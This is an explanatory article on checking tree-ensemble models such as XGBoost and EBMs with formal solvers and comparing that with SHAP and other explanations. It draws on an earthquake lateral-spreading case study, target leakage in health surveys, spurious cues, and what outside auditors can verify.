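Counting examples is harder than finding one. With limits of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems, and the next best method solved 721. XCount solved fewer than half of the problems for models with more than 400 different tests, and an ordinary boosted model can easily have more than that.

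Naik and colleagues also used the counts to compare models trained on census data with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty that discourages unnecessary splits. More regularisation reduced the number of sensitive regions and barely affected accuracy. A bank could therefore use the count to help choose between two equally accurate models.

They suggest that a regulator might require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of the input space. But every region counts equally, regardless of its size or how many applicants it contains. A region might cover incomes from 30,000 to 60,000 or from 61,900 to 62,100, and it might contain a thousand applicants or none. A model with 1% of its regions affected could therefore be unfair to far more than 1% of applicants, or to none.

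### Counterexamples that never occur

A solver can return any input that fits the formula, even an unrealistic one. In another experiment, Devos and colleagues looked for a single word that would greatly change the number of views a model predicted for a YouTube video. They found a set of words for which adding "Christmas" reduced the prediction from 1 million views to 1,000. The set included "avengers", "Paul", "fashion" and "king", and it is hard to imagine anyone using all of them for one video. The census model has a similar problem because its data label some people as husbands and others as wives, so changing only a person's sex can produce a record of a female husband.

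Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that the examples earlier sensitivity checks find often lie far from the training data, which makes them hard to interpret and of little practical use.

The objection applies only to counterexamples. If a solver proves that no input breaks a rule, no realistic input breaks it either, so the bank needs to check whether an input is realistic only when the solver finds a violation.

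One way to rule out impossible inputs is to add known facts to the formula, such as the relation between the bank's monthly and annual income columns. Devos and colleagues did this for a model that estimates the chance of a goal in football. There, for example, a player can't take a penalty with their hands. The researchers found it difficult to list all such facts in advance, but an expert can look at the solver's first answers, work out why any are impossible, add the missing facts and run the search again.

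Facts of this kind exclude impossible inputs but not improbable ones. Varshney and colleagues instead make the solver search for examples close to the data. Kumar says their method combines MILP and SMT and can handle ensembles of 800 trees.

Yajima and Matsui (2026), in *PINE*, offer a way to decide how close is close enough. Their aim is to remove trees from a model without changing its predictions on realistic inputs, but an analyst could restrict the search for a rule violation in the same way. They first fit a simple probability model to part of the data and give each input a score s(x) = −log p(x), so unusual inputs get high scores. They then calculate the scores of n other cases and set the limit τ at the k-th lowest, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If future inputs come from the same source as those cases, then

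Pr[s(x<sub>new</sub>) ≤ τ] ≥ 1 − α.

With 999 cases and α = 0.05, the limit is the 950th lowest score, and a new applicant has at least a 95% chance of falling in the region. The solver then searches only that region.

Restricting the search makes each counterexample more relevant but makes a proof weaker. If the bank receives 100,000 applications a year, about 5,000 could fall outside a 95% region, and the proof would not cover them. These would be the unusual applicants, for whom the model had the least training data. Few applicants are 23 and earn 62,000, so a restricted search might miss the fault the bank needs to find. The guarantee could also fail in a recession, when new applicants no longer resemble the old ones.

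The bank could run both searches. A proof over the whole domain would show that the rule holds for every possible input. If the solver found a violation instead, the restricted search would help the bank judge whether it was likely to affect real applicants.

### Rule, domain and arithmetic

A proof covers only the rule the analyst wrote. A model that satisfies the income rule can still use debt or age in absurd ways, and Kumar describes such rules as necessary conditions that don't guarantee a correct model.

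A proof covers only the stated domain. A proof for incomes up to 500,000 doesn't apply to an applicant who earns 600,000. But within its domain, a proof covers every input, including those that a finite set of tests skips. In Kumar's earthquake model, a grid of 1.6 billion points missed a violation that the solver found in 0.19 seconds.

The formula must also match the software's arithmetic. Urban and Miné note that some verification tools use exact real numbers, while programs use rounded floating-point numbers. XGBoost stores its numbers with 32 bits, so a threshold of 0.42 in the solver may have a slightly different value in XGBoost. An input between the two values would then follow one branch in the solver and another in XGBoost. Kumar therefore rounded the thresholds and inputs to 32 bits before giving them to the solver. The formula must also include the model's base score, a constant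 that XGBoost stores separately from the trees, because omitting it would shift every total.

Kumar confirmed every counterexample by running it through the actual XGBoost model and getting the same score. A proof can't be confirmed this way because it has no single input to rerun. XGBoost can also make small rounding errors when it adds up the leaf values, so a total that the solver calculates as just below 0 could come out just above 0 in XGBoost. An analyst can allow for this by proving a slightly stricter rule, for instance that the score stays below −0.001.

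## What happened when SHAP and formal checks were applied to the same classifier?

Kumar used a solver to check the models in the earthquake study and drew SHAP charts for one of them. One chart seemed to justify a prediction that broke a safety rule. Kumar concludes that explanations are no substitute for formal verification. How strongly this example supports that conclusion depends on what the chart showed, where the safety rules came from and how badly the model broke them.

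### The sites and the rules

The data come from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2026) describes the same 7,291 sites. A site counts as spreading if aerial or satellite measurements show that the ground moved at least 0.3 metres sideways. This happened at 3,055 sites, so a model that always predicted "no spreading" would be right 58% of the time.

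Kumar's models use four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the river, the slope, and the strength of the shaking as a fraction of gravity (g). The solver checked four rules:

- **Depth:** the model never predicts spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres.
- **Shaking:** stronger shaking never lowers the score, all else equal.
- **Distance:** the model never predicts spreading more than 2.5 km from the river if the shaking is below 0.35 g.
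- **Flat ground:** the model never predicts spreading at such distant, weakly shaken sites if the slope is also below 0.1%.

The flat-ground rule only adds a condition to the distance rule, so any model that satisfies the distance rule satisfies both. The search covered each feature's full range in the data, excluding two outlying sites.

### Results by model

Kumar tested XGBoost and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). An EBM is an additive model built from small boosted trees. Its score is the sum of one curve per feature and tables for some pairs of features, so a user can plot every part of the model.

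| Model | Depth | Shaking | Distance | Flat ground | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 82.5% |
| XGBoost, monotone | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 69.3% |
| EBM, unconstrained | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | 80.1% |
| EBM, monotone in shaking | Broken | Proved | Broken | Broken | 70.5% |
| EBM, monotone in all features | Broken | Proved | Proved | Proved | 67.2% |

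The monotone XGBoost model's score could only fall as groundwater depth or distance from the river increased, and only rise as shaking increased. The model still predicted spreading at a site where the groundwater was 5.014 metres deep, because the site was 11 metres from the river.

The fully constrained EBM broke the depth rule at 5.003 metres, with a predicted probability of 50.3%. Kumar calls this a thin margin, but the solver's example, a site with a slope of 2.5% and shaking of 0.46 g, need not be the worst one. The score can't fall as either increases, so a steeper site with stronger shaking would score at least as high. If a model is monotone in every feature, the analyst can check the depth rule with a single prediction for the riskiest site it covers, with groundwater just over 5 metres deep, zero distance to the river, the steepest slope and the strongest shaking.

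Kumar also trained 33 variants with different settings and tested whether they obeyed the shaking rule by varying the shaking at 120 sample sites. The unconstrained XGBoost models were 74.0% to 84.2% accurate and broke the rule at all 120 sites. The monotone models never broke it, but they were only 68.3% to 70.0% accurate. None of the 33 variants was more than 80% accurate while fully obeying even this one rule.

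### A chart that looked reasonable

The SHAP chart was for a site with groundwater at 5.65 metres, 1.21 km from the river, with a slope of 4.86% and shaking of 0.51 g. The unconstrained XGBoost model predicted spreading with 91% confidence, which breaks the depth rule. The SHAP values were:

| Feature | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Distance to the river | +1.67 |
| Shaking | +0.61 |
| Slope | +0.52 |
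| Groundwater depth | −0.12 |

Kumar expects an engineer to read this as "close to a free face, strong shaking, steep slope" and to find the prediction reasonable. (A free face is an open edge, such as a riverbank.) Groundwater depth, the feature that makes the prediction a violation, comes last.

But the chart described the model correctly. The four values add up to 2.68, and with an average output of about −0.37 they give the model's score of 2.31. Depth contributed only −0.12. With the other values unchanged, it would have had to contribute −2.43 or less to prevent a prediction of spreading. An engineer who knows the depth rule can therefore diagnose the fault from depth's low ranking, which shows that depth barely affected a prediction it should have decided.

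That engineer wouldn't need the chart to establish the violation, because the input shows groundwater deeper than 5 metres and the model predicts spreading. An engineer without the rule could miss the violation, but the solver needed the rule too, and its contribution was to search for a case that broke it.

A second warning in the chart is that distance from the river contributed most to the prediction of spreading, with a SHAP value of +1.67, even though the riverbank was 1.21 km away. *Explainable AI models for predicting liquefaction-induced lateral spreading* (Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje, 2024) describes an earlier model of the same earthquake, in which distance had SHAP values above +2 only within about 175 metres of the river and values near zero at moderate distances. An engineer might well have questioned the +1.67, but Kumar reports no test of how engineers read the chart.

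Without a rule from outside the model, even a careful comparison of explanations can miss this kind of fault. *Self-Verifying Anomaly Detection using Explainable AI for Cybersecurity of DER Networks* (2026) describes a system that detects attacks on small power sources connected to the grid. The system labels an alert "verified" if the SHAP values and the decision rules extracted from its LightGBM model agree closely enough on which features mattered and in which direction. The SHAP values and the rules come from the same model, so they can agree perfectly even when the prediction is bad. The Christchurch model relied on distance, so a check of this kind could have marked its 91% prediction as verified.

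### What SHAP had already exposed

SHAP had revealed the broken shaking rule two years before the solver did. The 2024 model was also an XGBoost classifier, trained on data from 6,505 sites with five features, including elevation. In Hsiao and colleagues' SHAP plots, strong shaking often lowered the model's score for spreading. Shaking of 0.532 g contributed −2.05 to the score at one site, while weaker shaking of 0.376 g contributed +1.29 at another.

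They then looked for the cause in the training data. Of the sites with shaking above 0.52 g, 83% had not spread, compared with 58% of all sites. The model had learned a real pattern in the data, which the researchers found by using SHAP.

Kumar's SHAP plot shows the same reversal, where values drop sharply between 0.42 g and 0.52 g. The solver confirmed it by finding a pair of inputs for which raising only the shaking from 0.42 g to 0.52 g lowers the score by 0.15. This rules out the possibility that the drop on the plot came from other features that vary with shaking. But the unconstrained XGBoost models broke the rule at all 120 sample sites, so an analyst could have proved the violation by rerunning the model with stronger shaking at almost any site.

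The solver was more useful for the distance rule. The model broke this rule only between 2.500 and 2.505 km from the river, on ground with a slope below 0.05%. That strip is narrower than the gaps in the grid of 1.6 billion test points, so the grid missed it. The solver also proved that the fully constrained EBM obeys the distance rule everywhere, which no number of SHAP charts could establish. For that model, though, one prediction at the riskiest site the rule covers would have proved this too, as with the depth rule.

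### How serious were the violations?

The strip is five metres wide, and the solver found an example in it with a predicted probability of 54%. If Kumar had set the limit at 2.51 km instead of 2.5 km, the unconstrained XGBoost model would apparently have passed both the distance rule and the flat-ground rule. Kumar describes the depth and distance limits as local to Christchurch, so a small change in engineering judgement could turn two of the four failures into passes.

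The model violated the depth rule at every limit Kumar tested, from 3 to 6 metres in half-metre steps. With a limit of 5.5 metres, the solver still found a site with a predicted probability of about 80%. The solver's first counterexample to the 5-metre rule, at 5.001 metres with a predicted probability of 52%, understates the fault.

Few real sites have such deep groundwater. In the 2024 dataset, it was deeper than 3.7 metres at only 117 of the 6,505 sites. The solver's results are therefore weak evidence of how many predictions for Christchurch were wrong, but they show that the model is unreliable where it had little data. An engineer using it in a city with deeper groundwater would meet such cases more often.

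The distance rule has a different weakness. If it ignores small streams, a prediction that breaks it could be correct. The 2024 study measured distance to the Avon River, and its model missed a cluster of spreading sites along a smaller stream. One of these sites was 2.1 km from the Avon and had moved 0.388 metres. This weakness probably doesn't justify the violations Kumar found, because none of the training sites in that region had spread.

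### Why the rules cost so much accuracy

Most of the lost accuracy comes from the shaking rule. Making the EBM monotone in shaking alone lowered its accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining all four features lowered it by 12.9. Enforcing the depth and distance rules might barely lower accuracy. Kumar mentions clamping the output as a possible extension. A line of code that changed every prediction beyond 5 metres to "no spreading" would satisfy the depth rule and affect very few sites, but it wouldn't change what the trees had learned.

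In credit scoring, monotone constraints usually reduce performance much less. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, compared constrained and unconstrained boosted trees on five datasets with three software libraries. The largest relative loss in AUC, a measure of ranking, was 2.9%, and the loss on the two largest datasets was at most 0.2%. AUC and accuracy aren't directly comparable, but the difference is large.

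Koklev constrained a feature only if economic reasoning gave a clear direction, checked the directions against the training data, and left doubtful features unconstrained. The constraints therefore mostly matched patterns already in the data. In Christchurch, the constraint came from physics, and the data showed the opposite pattern.

At least three things could explain that disagreement, and one is a missing feature. Hsiao and colleagues (2026) used data in which 35 training sites had both strong shaking and shallow groundwater, yet only two of those sites spread. They suggest that a factor missing from the model's inputs, such as soil type, held the ground in place.

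Hsiao and colleagues' own earlier experiment, from 2024, gives this explanation little support. When they added four measures of soil type and strength to the XGBoost model, its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.8%, and strong shaking still made the model less likely to predict spreading. A version with only the soil-type measures, and without slope, reached 85.5%. The soil measures may have been too crude, since they summarised only the four metres of soil below the water table.

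Another possible reason is that some labels are wrong. Among higher-lying sites with shaking between 0.43 g and 0.47 g, 77% were labelled as spreading. But the New Zealand Geotechnical Database, which relied on cracks seen in the ground, recorded "minor liquefaction with no apparent lateral movement" at those sites. If the cracks are the better evidence, the labels exaggerate spreading at moderate shaking, which makes strong shaking look safer by comparison. A model that follows the shaking rule then loses accuracy partly because its predictions don't match the wrong labels. Labels could also affect how the models use distance from the river. *Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM)*, a course notebook on Kumar's dataset, shows a site 1.55 km from the river, with shaking of 0.45 g, that is labelled as spreading. An unconstrained EBM gives it a 98.7% probability of spreading.

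The pattern may also come from where the shaking happened to be strongest. Many of the strongly shaken sites that didn't spread were on higher ground, far from the river. Kumar's models don't use elevation, so they could have learned to treat strong shaking as a sign of such places. This shortcut improves test accuracy because the test sites come from the same earthquake, but it could fail in another earthquake.

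In 2026, Hsiao and colleagues redrew parts of an EBM by hand to match what engineers expect. The edits fixed 56 test predictions but made 109 correct ones wrong, lowering test accuracy from 80% to 75%. One of the sites affected was 90 metres from the river and had shaking of 0.52 g, but it didn't spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its table for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. After the edits, the same table contributed +3.2 and the prediction was wrong.

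### Similar comparisons in other fields

Nobody seems to have repeated Kumar's comparison on other data, and the three Christchurch papers share an author. The closest studies elsewhere test whether the few features an explanation gives as the reason for a prediction are enough to guarantee it.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, used a solver to test two popular explanation methods, LIME and Anchor, on XGBoost models. LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, and Anchor looks for a short list of feature values that should be enough to produce that prediction. When a model classified a pit viper as a reptile, Anchor's explanation was that the animal had no hair, milk, teeth or fins. A toad in the same dataset also has none of these, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

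The table shows how often the solver found such a counterexample.

| Dataset | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 61.3% | 80.5% |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% |

These failure rates reflect a strict standard. Both methods aim only to describe the model's behaviour near one input, but a single counterexample anywhere in the input space refutes an explanation, even one describing a person who could not exist. A refuted explanation may still hold for nearly all realistic cases.

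*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) tested whether the features in SHAP, Anchor and LIME explanations guaranteed the prediction, using background knowledge to exclude impossible inputs. SHAP did best, usually with more than 80% of its explanations correct, compared with more than 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. However, the great majority of the correct explanations from all three methods included features that weren't needed to guarantee the prediction. SHAP gives a value to every feature, so it may have done better partly because its lists of features were longer, which makes them more likely to guarantee a prediction.

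These experiments test whether an explanation is true of the model. SHAP's values for the Christchurch site would have passed a simpler version of that test because they added up to the right score. The experiments don't measure how often a person with a SHAP chart would notice that a model breaks a rule. To measure that, researchers would have to give engineers the charts, with and without the written rules, and count the violations they miss.

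## How can one find out whether the learned rule is the right one?

An explanation can describe a model accurately even when the model's rule is wrong about the world. A correct SHAP chart for the bank's classifier would give the application channel a large value, but it would not show that a dishonest broker caused the pattern.

The application channel is an accidental cue, a feature that predicts the outcome only because of circumstances peculiar to the training data. Target leakage is a different fault, in which the input features include information that won't be available when someone needs the prediction. Suppose the bank's loan records include the number of payment reminders it sent to each borrower. A classifier could use that column to identify nearly every default, both in training and on held-out loans. But the bank sends reminders only after it has made a loan, so every new applicant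 has a zero in that column and the classifier would approve almost everyone.

An importance chart for this classifier would correctly put reminders at the top. An analyst who knew when the bank sends them would see the problem at once, but might miss it if the column were called "contacts".

### What accurate predictions and faithful explanations leave open

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that no improvement in accuracy or in explanation methods can close the gap between explaining a model and explaining the phenomenon it predicts. They consider a phenomenon f, a model h that predicts it, and an explanation g of the model. The model is reliable if its predictions match the outcomes of f, and the explanation is faithful if it describes h correctly. These two properties don't establish that f works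 the way g describes, though scientists often conclude that it does. Checking reliability compares predictions with outcomes, and checking faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither check uses any information about how f works.

Their example is an X-ray model that might rely on how patients are positioned instead of on signs of disease. If positioning matches the diagnosis at every hospital the researchers can test, a model that uses positioning and one that uses signs of disease will make identical predictions, so no test at those hospitals can tell them apart. Adding hospitals helps only if positioning doesn't match the diagnosis at one of them. A single sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which the model uses, but researchers would have to create that case or know from other evidence where to find one.

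Oh and Jin also claim that the gap remains even when a model agrees with the phenomenon on every possible input, since the model could still reach the right answers by a different mechanism. This matters to a biologist who wants to know how a disease works, but much less to a bank that only needs the right output for each applicant.

One reply is that developers can build known causes into a model, for instance with a monotone constraint, so that a faithful explanation has to describe something real. Oh and Jin answer that the knowledge then came from the developers, not the model. They are right, but the source of the knowledge doesn't matter to someone who only wants to check a rule.

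A stronger reply is that many users want only predictions, so a good record on the relevant population is enough for them. An insurer can estimate how many policyholders will die next year without knowing why. Oh and Jin accept this for predictions and dispute only claims about mechanism. But people often act on a prediction in ways that change the outcome, and then the reason for a pattern matters even to users with no scientific interest in it.

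### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

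The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home, where their risk would have been much higher. Testing on held-out patients couldn't reveal the danger, because those patients had received the same care.

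People noticed the problem because they could read the rule and knew enough medicine to find it strange. To explain the rule, they also had to know how hospitals treat asthma, because none of the dataset's 46 features records intensive care. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which the features don't record either.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. It could have corrected them, for instance by removing the asthma feature and retraining. It chose logistic regression instead because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment that made pregnancy look protective.

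Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on 9,847 patients from the project and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than a random forest's 0.846, and its plots showed that it too had learned that asthma lowers risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower risk. The researchers suspected the same cause but wanted to investigate before editing those parts of the model, since a plot can look the same whether a condition protects patients or gets them better care.

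In slides for a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unedited model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer needs to predict deaths under existing care, while a doctor needs to know what would happen without that care. Test accuracy can't confirm that a repair worked. A model edited so that asthma raises the predicted risk would probably do worse on the test patients, because those with asthma had received intensive care.

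### Removing a suspect feature and retraining

An obvious way to test whether a feature leaks the answer is to delete it, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) did this in stages in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used a 2022 US telephone health survey of 442,067 people, 5.7% of whom reported ever having been diagnosed with a heart attack. Published models for this task usually have an AUC of about 0.89.

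Before training any models, the researchers sorted the 39 features into five sets by risk of leakage. They then trained ten kinds of model on each set, from logistic regression to tabular foundation models. The table shows the average AUC for three of these models.

| Features | Number | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 39 | 0.8907 | 0.8930 | 0.8927 |
| Without angina or coronary disease, and without chest scans | 37 | 0.8407 | 0.8430 | 0.8430 |
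| Also without stroke | 36 | 0.8332 | 0.8353 | 0.8354 |
| The 37, limited to questions asked in both 2022 and 2023 | 34 | 0.8388 | 0.8413 | 0.8411 |
| Only facts that people can report without a clinician's input | 15 | 0.8178 | 0.8223 | 0.8225 |

Removing the first two features lowered the scores of all ten models by about 0.05, leaving them within 0.0045 of one another. The area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on how many of the people a model flags have had a heart attack, fell much further, from 0.428 to 0.264 for XGBoost.

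Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to leakage and say that a model given a respondent's angina status is "transcribing a record back to itself". That may be too strong, because angina can come before a heart attack and be a legitimate warning sign. A survey that asks about past diagnoses at a single moment doesn't show which came first for each person, so some of the lost 0.05 may be real predictive information. Retraining measured how much the two features contributed, but calling them leaks required medical judgement. The researchers also warn that some of the remaining features, such as the time since a person's last check-up, may reflect care that followed the heart attack.

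A small fall in accuracy can be misleading too. In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) audited a popular collection of real and fake news articles, using linear text classifiers and a neural network instead of trees. A classifier that saw only each article's topic label had a perfect F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses), because the real and fake articles shared no topic labels. The name of one news agency also appeared in 99.2% of the real articles, and many articles were duplicates. When Verma removed all three leaks and retrained, F1 fell only from 0.9935 to 0.9814.

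The leaks barely mattered because the text contained many other clues to the publisher. After Verma deleted the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, F1 was still 0.926. A bank that removes the application channel but keeps the commission column would see the same effect on a smaller scale. Training a classifier on the suspect feature alone, as Verma did with the topic label, avoids this problem because no other feature can take its place.

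### SHAP and LIME against a known ranking

Bin Tareaf and colleagues also tested how well explanation methods recover a feature ranking that is known exactly. An EBM provides such a ranking because one can calculate its importance scores directly from its curves and tables instead of estimating them. The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

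| Method | Model explained | Agreement with the EBM's exact ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP, 10,000 samples | XGBoost | 0.884 |
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | EBM | 0.724 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | EBM | 0.870 |
| LIME, any number of samples | EBM | About 0.63 |

The TreeSHAP result compares two different models. XGBoost's predictions were very similar to the EBM's, but models can make similar predictions while relying on different features, as the bank's salary and deposits models do. Even a perfect explanation of XGBoost might therefore disagree with the EBM's ranking, so the 0.884 isn't evidence of an error in TreeSHAP.

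KernelSHAP, which estimates SHAP values for any kind of model, and LIME were applied to the EBM itself, so their results don't have this problem. LIME did worst, with only about six of the EBM's true top ten features in its own top ten. KernelSHAP's agreement with the EBM improved with more samples, but it might never reach 1, because an EBM can keep the joint effect of two features as a separate term while SHAP divides it between them.

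An EBM trained on all 39 features also has exact importance scores. They would accurately describe how it uses the angina column, but would not show whether that use is leakage. Readable models can also disagree about the data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) found that additive models fitted to the same dataset disagreed about whether it contained racial bias.

### Other hospitals and later years

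If a classifier relies on a cue that predicts the label only by accident in its training data, it should do worse on data where that accident is absent. Oh and Jin describe a 2021 experiment in which DeGrave and colleagues trained neural networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The positive and negative images came from different sources, and the networks had learned to use details such as the markers that distinguish the left and right sides of the body. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

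Tree ensembles can perform well at hospitals they weren't trained on. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), a gradient-boosted model that predicts deaths in intensive care had a median AUC of 0.817 across 115 outside hospitals, compared with 0.730 for an early version of the paper's own neural model. Cues found only at the original hospital can't explain much of the boosted model's performance, although a cue that all the hospitals share could.

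New data from the same source is a weaker test. Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied their 2022 models, without retraining, to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey. No model's AUC fell by more than 0.0016. These models didn't use angina, but a model that did would probably also have passed, since people who have had heart attacks would be just as likely to report angina in 2023 as in 2022.

Verma's results show the same weakness more clearly. The news classifiers did almost as well on later articles from the same collection, but on LIAR, an independent set of fact-checked political claims, their AUC was between 0.54 and 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. LIAR contains short statements rather than full articles, so the change of format may explain part of the drop.

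A model can also do reasonably well at a new site and still be of little use there. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) tested a commercial warning system on 8,206 hospital stays. The system's AUC was 0.73, better than the 0.62 of a simpler early-warning score. But the AUC did not show that the system typically reached its alert threshold seven hours after the patient's first lactate test, which doctors often order when they already suspect sepsis.

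### Changing only the suspected cue

Another test is to change the suspected cue in an input, keep everything else the same and rerun the model. In the X-ray experiment, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between positive and negative images. This changed the networks' outputs far more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turn this into a score. They take inputs that don't contain the cue and that the model doesn't assign to class j, the class associated with the cue. The score is

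Pr[the model predicts class j after the cue is added].

In their experiments, a score above 0.85 meant that a model relied on the cue, and a score below 0.1 for every cue they tested meant that it didn't.

The bank could take 900 approved applications from its branches, change the channel to "broker" and rerun the classifier. If the classifier then refused 270 of them, the score would be 0.3. Some of the altered records would be unrealistic, such as a broker application with no commission. The score would also show only that the decisions depend on the channel, not whether they should. Raising a debt from 5,000 to 50,000 would turn approvals into refusals too, but those refusals would be reasonable.

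### Changing the world

To find out whether the channel affects repayment, the bank would have to run an experiment on applicants instead of on the model. It could randomly assign 2,000 willing applicants, half to a branch and half to an honest broker, and lend to all of them on the same terms. If about 10% of loans default regardless of channel, the groups' default rates would differ by less than 2.6 percentage points in 95% of such trials. A much larger difference would suggest that the channel affects repayment.

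In medicine, such experiments are often impossible. To test the asthma rule directly, a hospital would have to withhold intensive care from randomly chosen patients. Caruana and colleagues note that it usually isn't ethical to change or randomise care to collect better training data.

An unplanned change in the data can test what a model has learned. In 2015, the hospital records behind *AI Gone Astray* (2022) switched to a new system of diagnosis codes, which changed how staff recorded illnesses but not the illnesses themselves. The researchers had built sepsis models from the published feature list of a commercial system, and the models' AUC fell by between 0.08 and 0.20 over time. When they retrained the models without diagnosis codes, the drop shrank by 0.15. This is good evidence that the models depended on the old codes, but it is less conclusive than a controlled experiment because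 other practices changed too, such as how intensive care units took microbiology samples in later years.

### Planting a false cue

Researchers can also deliberately add a false cue to the training data and see whether an explanation method finds it. This tests the method rather than any particular model in use. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty and trained neural networks to estimate bone age from the images. They then produced heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to the prediction.

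When an image contained the tag, the heatmaps usually highlighted it. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal heatmap that marked only the tag. But they scored 0.46 to 0.61 for a normal model that ignored the tag, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the model uses the tag. The methods also did poorly when the planted cue was a blurred background, which is harder to see than a tag.

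Images without the tag contained nothing suspicious to highlight. Three of the four methods did produce noticeably different heatmaps for the normal and faulty models, but a developer with only one model cannot make that comparison.

### Do people notice a cue nobody told them about?

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the one missing from the Christchurch research. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one group about possible false cues and told the other nothing. These are the median ratings for the models that relied on a false cue:

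| Explanation | Not told | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Among people who weren't told about the cues, no explanation led them to clearly reject the faulty models. The explanations still seem to have had some effect, although Adebayo and colleagues conclude that they were ineffective. With heatmaps or concept scores, the median was 3 for faulty models and 4 for normal ones. Only people who knew about the cues and saw concept scores clearly rejected the faulty models, and concept scores require someone to name the suspected cue in advance.

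That experiment used images, but *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 data scientists on a table of census data with planted faults. Five had SHAP charts for a LightGBM model, and six had an additive model with its own plots. For 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000, the researchers had replaced their age with 38, the average, which produced a spike in predicted income at that age. They asked every participant about the relationship between age and income, and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing the problem. Only four noticed it. One participant saw the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

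On average, the participants found about 2.5 of the six problems in the study. Only one participant noticed that the same type of employer appeared under three different names. The sample was small, and nobody worked without an explanation, so the study doesn't establish whether the charts helped.

In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, some saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across all versions of the survey, about two thirds of participants rated the model as ready for use.

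Clinicians can miss a false cue even when an explanation shows it to them. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study in which clinicians diagnosed patients with respiratory failure. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 when heatmaps accompanied its predictions. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that relied on signs of age such as low bone density. According to Michigan Engineering, the heatmaps highlighted these irrelevant areas.

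The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 points with them. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a benefit from heatmaps of up to about 7 points.

People also draw conclusions that explanations don't justify. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), four participants inferred which way to change a feature from its contribution to one prediction, an inference that SHAP values can't support. All the participants tried to work out how features ranked from curves that showed only how a prediction responds to one feature at a time.

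## What can an outside auditor establish?

Kumar could run a solver on the earthquake models because they were Kumar's own. An outside auditor has to work with whatever the owner provides. The bank might provide a set of explanations, permission to submit test applications, the file that holds the trees, or the full record of how it trained them.

### Explanations supplied by the owner

A model's owner can construct explanations that misrepresent it, so an auditor needs a way to verify that the explanations describe the model in use. Suppose the bank sends SHAP charts for 500 refused applicants. The charts might come from last quarter's model, or from an average over 25 retrained models. The auditor can check that each applicant's values add up to the reported score, but the bank also supplied that score.

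A better check is to compare the charts with the letters the applicants received. If a chart's total implies approval but the letter was a refusal, the chart describes some other model. Agreement in all 500 cases would prove much less, because two models can make the same decisions while one relies on salary and the other on deposits.

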